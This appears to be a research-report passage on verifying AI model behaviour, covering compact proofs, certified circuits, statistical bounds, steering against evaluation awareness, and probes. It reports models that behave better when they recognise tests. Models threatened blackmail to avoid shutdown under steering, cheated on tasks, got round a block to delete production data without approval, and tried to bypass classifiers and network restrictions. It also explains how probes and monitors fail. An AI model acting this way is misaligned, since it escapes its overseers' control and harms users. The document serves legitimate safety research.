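An explanation of how a model works can make a proof about all its inputs much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues showed this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head, no MLP and only 8,320 weights. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. The 151 models they trained were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average.

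Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. This allows the proof to check only simpler sequences, which keep the largest and last numbers of an original sequence and contain at most one other number from it. If the model is right on all the simpler sequences for an original, it must be right on the original too.

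To shorten the proof further, they assumed the worst case for parts of the model they had not explained. A proof has to allow for the most damaging value such a part could take, whereas mean ablation uses its average value. In the two-unit network with x1 = 3 and x2 up to 3, the most damaging value of h2 is 2, which reduces the guaranteed output to 0.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
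|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for combining bounds more tightly | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate one part of the model crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs cannot rule out as many errors. Suppose a calculation contains 100 unrelated errors, each between −1 and 1. They will usually cancel to a total of 10 or less, but a proof that uses no information about their structure must allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

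The guarantees can also help compare explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* treats compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. Checking every input gives a perfect bound without explaining anything, so *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) also considers the length of the proof. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends this kind of proof to an MLP, a component the number-picking models lacked.

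Larger language models remain out of reach. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, an autoencoder that uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations of several layers. The proof bounds the reconstruction error ε layer by layer:

ε_l = K_l · ε_(l−1) + t_l

Here K_l is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference, and t_l is the error the layer adds. If K_l is 2 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 can grow to 10.24 even when the layers add no error. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but useless for the whole model.

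### Stability when the examples change

Random sampling makes guarantees possible for larger models, but they are guarantees of something else. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, ask whether a circuit would change if researchers changed the examples they used to find it. They repeat the search 1,000 times, randomly deleting some of the examples each time, and keep only the components that nearly every search selects. If p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the required share of searches, the number of changes the guarantee covers is

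r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p), rounded down

The usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give r = 1, which means that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, adding, removing or replacing one example would not change the status of a certified component. Larger collections of examples allowed guarantees for up to 59 changes.

The method works on GPT-2 small and on ResNet-101, a much larger image classifier than those Hadad and colleagues used. It guarantees which components belong to the circuit, but not what the circuit does on new inputs. On one set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits classified 94 per cent correctly, compared with 7 per cent for the full model. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. The circuits' much higher accuracy is also poor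 evidence that they explain the model's behaviour on those photographs.

### Bounds that remain valid while testing continues

Intervention scores such as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) are averages over a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses such a sample to bound the average over everything that the testers could have drawn:

θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

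D is a distribution of inputs, Π is a distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 when the network and a proposed explanation agree after a swap and 0 otherwise, θ is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over D and Π.

When researchers fix the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|sample average − θ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

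This requires 738 tests for 95 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.05. The formula doesn't include the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so a large model needs no more tests than a small one, although each test takes more computation.

But researchers often check results as they come in and stop when they seem good enough. Each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result, and the formula does not allow for this. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which hold for every n at once. A simple version gives the n-th check a share of the permitted error, δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), with the shares adding up to δ. After 738 tests, the margin is 0.109 instead of 0.05.

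A second version is tighter when the scores vary little. For each candidate value c of θ, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against c. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(Y − c)

The gambler chooses λ, between −0.5 and 0.5, before seeing the score. If c is the true average, the bets are fair and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, so researchers can reject c as the true average once the money reaches 20. If every score is 1 and c is 0.9, the largest permitted bet multiplies the money by 1.05 on each test, and it passes 20 after 62 tests. Asiaee's procedure starts with smaller bets and needed 64 tests to certify a score of at least 0.90 for an unaltered copy of a network, compared with 889 for the simpler method.

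These guarantees require testers to draw inputs independently from D and to choose the claim beforehand. Anyone who tests many components and reports the best one must correct for that selection. Testers may concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail if they weight the scores to correct for this choice. In Asiaee's direct comparison, however, ordinary sampling had the lowest median number of tests, both for exposing a poor simplification (88, against 118 and 201) and for certifying a good one (1,217, against 1,708 and 3,800).

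### Same network, different interventions

Asiaee simplified a digit classifier by keeping only the 256 of one layer's 512 units whose activity varied most. Each test gave each kept unit a probability p of being set to its value on another image, then compared the simplified network with the original.

| Probability of swapping each unit | Estimated agreement | Certified as at least 90%? |
|---|---|---|
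| 0.1 | 99.0% | Yes, after 64 tests |
| 0.5 | 68.9% | No |

Both rows use the same network, images and simplification. The simplified network works well as a substitute under mild interventions but poorly under severe ones, so a certificate that omitted p would be misleading.

The method also worked on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. Asiaee altered the prompts, restored the original activations of 13 attention heads and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. The average was 97.2 per cent, and 357 tests were enough to certify an average of at least 95 per cent. Scores are limited to between zero and 100 per cent, so they can hide interventions that overshoot or weaken the preference further.

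A statistical bound can be valid even if the score it bounds is a poor measure. For example, the untrained Pythia models that reached a perfect IIA with a powerful map could also be certified. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a chosen quantity but cannot determine whether that quantity captures the causal structure of interest.

### Inputs that the sample leaves out

If testers draw x2 only from the range 0 to 1, they could certify that removing h2 is harmless almost 100 per cent of the time, but the certificate would not apply to x2 = 3.

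Suppose one input in 1,000 has x1 = 3 and x2 = 3. A certificate that removing h2 is harmless for at least 99 per cent of inputs would be correct, even though removing h2 is harmful for every input with those values. Such a bound supports only the claim about averages, one of the four claims about a component distinguished earlier. About 300,000 tests without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the busy service described earlier would fail about 10,000 times a day.

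A statistical bound can extend to some other input distributions. If no input becomes more than ten times as common as it was in D, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold. No such factor exists for an input that D never produces, so the bound offers no protection against attackers who can choose such inputs. A proof over a region covers every input in that region, including any an attacker chooses.

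Researchers can also combine proofs with statistical bounds. If they prove that removing h2 has no effect when x2 is at most 1, and estimate that x2 exceeds 1 on at most 1 per cent of inputs, then removing h2 has an effect on at most 1 per cent of inputs. Alternatively, they can cap x2 at 1 in code, as described earlier, so that the proof covers every input.

### Describing all deployments

For a language model, the hard part is defining a region of inputs that is both useful and precise. "Every text of up to 1,000 tokens" is precise, but few interesting claims about components hold for all such texts. "Every harmful request" is closer to what developers want, but nobody can write it as a formula over tokens, because the formula would have to include paraphrases, translations and codes that nobody has invented yet.

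Proving a property for a small neighbourhood of inputs, as researchers do for images, doesn't solve this problem for text, because two requests can mean the same thing and have no tokens in common, and a slightly altered embedding may correspond to no text at all. The property must also be written as a formula that a verifier can check, and "the answer contains no usable instructions for making a weapon" is not such a formula.

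If the model uses tools, the region must also include any web pages and program outputs that might enter its context. A statistical bound doesn't require an exact boundary, but it does require testers to sample inputs at random, and they can't sample requests that users have not yet written.

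## From test to deployment

A model may behave differently in tests than in deployment because it can recognise from something about the tests that they are tests. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". As with the brake in the two-unit network, more tests of the same kind cannot reveal the difference.

A model's writing is a poor guide to what it recognises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two of Anthropic's models. When the institute asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 45.5 per cent of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test without prompting in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

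### Steering Claude away from "this is a test"

Developers have tried to imitate deployment by suppressing the internal representation of being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic steered the model along sparse autoencoder features related to testing, and along the difference between prompts that called a scenario fictional and prompts that called it real. The model then mentioned tests less often.

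Anthropic described a larger experiment in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. For each pair of prompts, one of which indicated a test, it subtracted the activations at every layer l to get a vector, and then pushed the model in the opposite direction:

v_l = a_l(test) − a_l(no test)

h_l,new = h_l − 0.1·c·v_l

The factor c is the same for all layers and is set so that a strength of 1 corresponds to the average length of an activation in the middle layer. A strength of 0.1 was roughly the most Anthropic could use without producing garbled or otherwise odd text.

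Anthropic tried four such vectors. Two came from the same set of system prompts about evaluation, with the activations recorded in different ways. A third contrasted fiction with reality. The fourth, "Testing vs. Conversation", contrasted two prompts, one describing the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and the other describing it as having a conversation.

| What Anthropic tested | Result of suppressing evaluation awareness |
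|---|---|
| Automated audit, in which another AI model probes Opus 4.6 in simulated scenarios | More misaligned behaviour with the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector, much smaller effects with the others |
| Opportunities to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail | Misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector |
| Instructions to mislead users, and prompts that invite flattery | Scores stayed near zero with every vector |
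| Biology questions | No significant change in accuracy |

In the audit, the steered model misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5. The largest increases were in cooperation with users' misuse and with harmful system prompts. Self-preservation and unprompted deception rose less.

Anthropic offered two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests. The unsteered audit is the better guide to deployment if the representation is also active on real attackers' requests, and the steered audit is better if it is not. Suppressing the representation in more simulated scenarios cannot settle which interpretation is right, but recording it during real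 attempts at misuse could help.

Later models gave similar results. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page that summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cooperated more with misuse after steering, but that the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The effect on deception was slightly larger in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, though Anthropic still considered it modest. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

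A more worrying result came from the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words using the average effect that small changes in it have on the model's output. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* describes how Anthropic applied it to Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an executive. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model never threatened blackmail. When Anthropic turned off the patterns for these and related words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concluded that the model may have behaved well originally in part because it was aware of the test.

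### Comparison with unrelated directions

Steering a model's activations in any direction might change its behaviour. Anthropic therefore also steered Opus 4.6 with vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and another about a train leaving it. These vectors changed the audit results much less than "Testing vs. Conversation" did.

This comparison makes it unlikely that the push alone caused the increase in misbehaviour. But the other three evaluation vectors also had little effect. Either "Testing vs. Conversation" captured the relevant representation better, or its effect came from something else that distinguishes its two prompts.

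A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using a blackmail scenario. According to a summary on gentic.news, steering with vectors unrelated to testing, including one about placing objects on a shelf, changed the blackmail rate as much as steering with vectors about evaluation. In that experiment, a change in the blackmail rate after steering was therefore not evidence that awareness of the test had been reducing blackmail.

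Similar doubts apply to steering in the other direction. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) increased features related to scheming in the language model GPT-OSS-20b, which raised the model's evaluation awareness. Increasing features related to sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) raised it by a similar amount. A feature's label therefore doesn't establish which concept produced the effect. Strong steering can also put the model into states it never reaches by itself, as described earlier.

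Null results are ambiguous too. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed evaluation awareness in two models and found no increase in self-preservation, which is some evidence that the models had not been hiding such a bias from the testers. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned tests most often (42.6 per cent) and had a low self-preservation score (12.7 per cent), but the researchers could not steer it, so they could not tell whether it lacked the bias or was concealing it.

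### Models whose deployment behaviour is known

Nobody knows what behaviour steering should reveal in a commercial model. Some researchers have therefore trained models to behave differently in tests, so they can check whether steering recovers the behaviour they built in.

Donnelly and colleagues describe one such model, trained by Tim Hua and others. It adds type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to its Python code in tests but not in deployment. Hua and others also trained it to treat any contact with one fictional company as a test. Steering the model towards deployment reduced the type hints, so the method can work for a harmless habit that researchers have deliberately tied to testing. A habit that arose by accident in ordinary training may be harder to uncover.

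Donnelly and colleagues built a model that recognises tests from more ordinary clues. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about the X100 series, a family of AI models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they recognise a test. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its written reasoning but to keep adding the symbol. Finally, they gave it a system prompt identifying it as an X100 model and compared the effects of adding a statement about testing and of steering the model towards deployment.

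| Prompts | No statement | Told "test" | Told "not a test" | Told "deployment" | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 98.3% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common errors | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 97.9% | 79.1% |
| BBH, difficult reasoning questions | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 61.0% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
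| WildChat, recorded conversations with real users | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 0.9% |

The figures are the share of answers that contain the symbol. Steering towards deployment removed nearly all the symbols on harmful requests. On MMLU, steering left more than 90 per cent of them, but telling the model that it was not in a test removed almost all of them. Steering alone might have suggested that the symbol's use on MMLU hardly depends on evaluation awareness.

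The same mistake is possible with Opus 4.6. Steering did not make it commit blackmail, but the steering may have been too weak in that scenario. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the invented documents explicitly linked the symbol to evaluation. The words "not a test" may therefore have affected the rule itself as well as the model's view of its situation.

Telling the model it was in deployment made little difference on most prompts. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so the statement does not contradict the clues in an exam question. This is a reason to be careful in claiming what a "deployment" vector suppresses.

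The trained model also differs from the commercial models in what it recognises. The symbol appeared more often on prompts that the original Qwen model had identified as exam questions (rank correlation 0.42) and slightly less often on prompts whose purpose the original model had found suspicious (−0.09). System cards mostly concern the second kind of recognition, such as a model's suspicion that a blackmail scenario is staged. The symbol was rare in tasks where the model used tools, even when the prompt stated that the model was in a test. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar format.

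### What remains after steering

Anthropic used an activation oracle to check how much evaluation awareness was left in the steered Opus 4.6. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained to answer questions about activations that researchers insert into it. Anthropic took the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript of the blackmail scenario, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the oracle's answers suggested a test. By this measure, steering reduced unspoken awareness substantially but left it fairly common, although the model had almost stopped mentioning tests.

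The counting method can overstate how much awareness remains after steering, because one report of awareness among 50 tokens is enough to count a transcript as aware. If an oracle wrongly reported awareness at 5 per cent of tokens, independently, it would count 92 per cent of completely unaware transcripts as aware (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92). Anthropic's comparison of steered and unsteered transcripts is therefore more informative than either rate alone. Donnelly and colleagues also found that oracles were weak at predicting the symbol in their own model. It is still uncertain how close the steered Opus 4.6 came to its state in real use.

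Even perfect steering would reproduce only one feature of deployment. It would leave out the tool results and server conditions that also affect a deployed model's actions, as well as the safeguards around it. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, and reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

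Safeguards can also make a system's behaviour worse in some respects. When classifiers flag a request to Claude Opus 5, they either block the conversation or pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran about 1,000 audit sessions with these safeguards on, and several scores were worse than for Opus 5 alone. Opus 4.8 is less well aligned, but Anthropic considers the combination safer because the older model is less able to help with something dangerous.

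### Reading recognition instead of suppressing it

Anthropic analysed Opus 5's internal states by reading them rather than changing them, using the tool from the first section that translates activations into phrases. The most prominent themes in the flagged transcripts included treating a task as graded and recognising an action as destructive. In one case, the model got round a block to delete data from a production table. Just before it did, the tool decoded phrases about the user having approved the deletion, although the user had not.

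Anthropic has since scored audit transcripts for whether such readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, lists the share of transcripts that met this standard:

| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

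A judge model assigns these scores by comparing the decoded phrases with what the tested model did. The scores are a plausible reading of each transcript, but they don't show that the model would have chosen differently if it hadn't been aware of being evaluated. cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

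A simple experiment with prompts suggests that models may behave better in tests than outside them. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws but was not set up as a trap. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

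Developers have also tried to make tests harder to recognise. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real internal use. But models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of real and synthetic data, Opus 4.7 scored 72 per cent and Opus 5 scored 95 per cent.

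### Probes on real conversations

Another approach is to monitor a model's internal states while people use it. Probes add little enough computation to make this practical, because they only read activations that the model computes anyway. Google DeepMind's linear probes transferred well in the test described earlier. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which examines probes for use with the company's commercial models, reports that probes perform poorly on long contexts and conversations of several turns. According to the paper, this is less surprising given that language models themselves have difficulty with such inputs.

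If a probe's scores are averaged over the whole prompt, it can miss harmful text in a long prompt even if it works equally well on every token. Suppose it gives a score of 1 to each of 50 harmful tokens and 0 to all others. The average score is 0.1 in a prompt of 500 tokens but 0.001 in one of 50,000, so a threshold that works for short prompts will miss the long one.

Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms. If the probe wrongly flags one harmless token in 100,000, independently of the others, it will flag about 0.5 per cent of harmless prompts with 500 tokens and 39 per cent of those with 50,000. Developers therefore have to test a probe on prompts as long as those it will be used on.

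Changes in the kind of prompt also matter. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether several methods could predict from activations which prompts would lead their model to add the symbol. They built the methods on the original Qwen model, so none could simply detect the symbol's new meaning. The table gives AUROC scores (0.5 is chance level) for activations recorded just before the model began its reasoning.

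| Prompts | Direction from contrasting prompts | Probe trained on reasoning about tests | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |

No method worked well on all four sets, even though the table shows only strong versions of the last three. The high scores on BBH are misleading because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

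The first method uses the same direction that Donnelly and colleagues used for steering. Pushing the model along it almost eliminated the symbol on WildChat, but the direction could not predict which WildChat prompts would produce the symbol without steering. A direction can therefore control a behaviour without recording what normally determines it. (The steering acted on six layers at once and the probe read only one, which may explain part of the difference.)

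WildChat is also an imperfect sample of deployment. Some of its users were trying out jailbreaks, so a model that treats their messages as tests may be right. Like any published set of conversations, it is limited to particular users, models and dates.

Monitoring a model in actual use avoids the need to stage a realistic test. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5 and found occasional attempts to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. This is direct evidence of how the model behaves in that setting, but the figure covers only the cases the monitors caught, and Anthropic's staff probably use the model for different tasks from the public.

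Developers can add recent traffic to the data they use to train and test a probe. The data then includes inputs that no tester thought of, such as long conversations and new file formats. It still does not cover tools that developers connect to the model later, or jailbreaks that attackers design after the probe is deployed.
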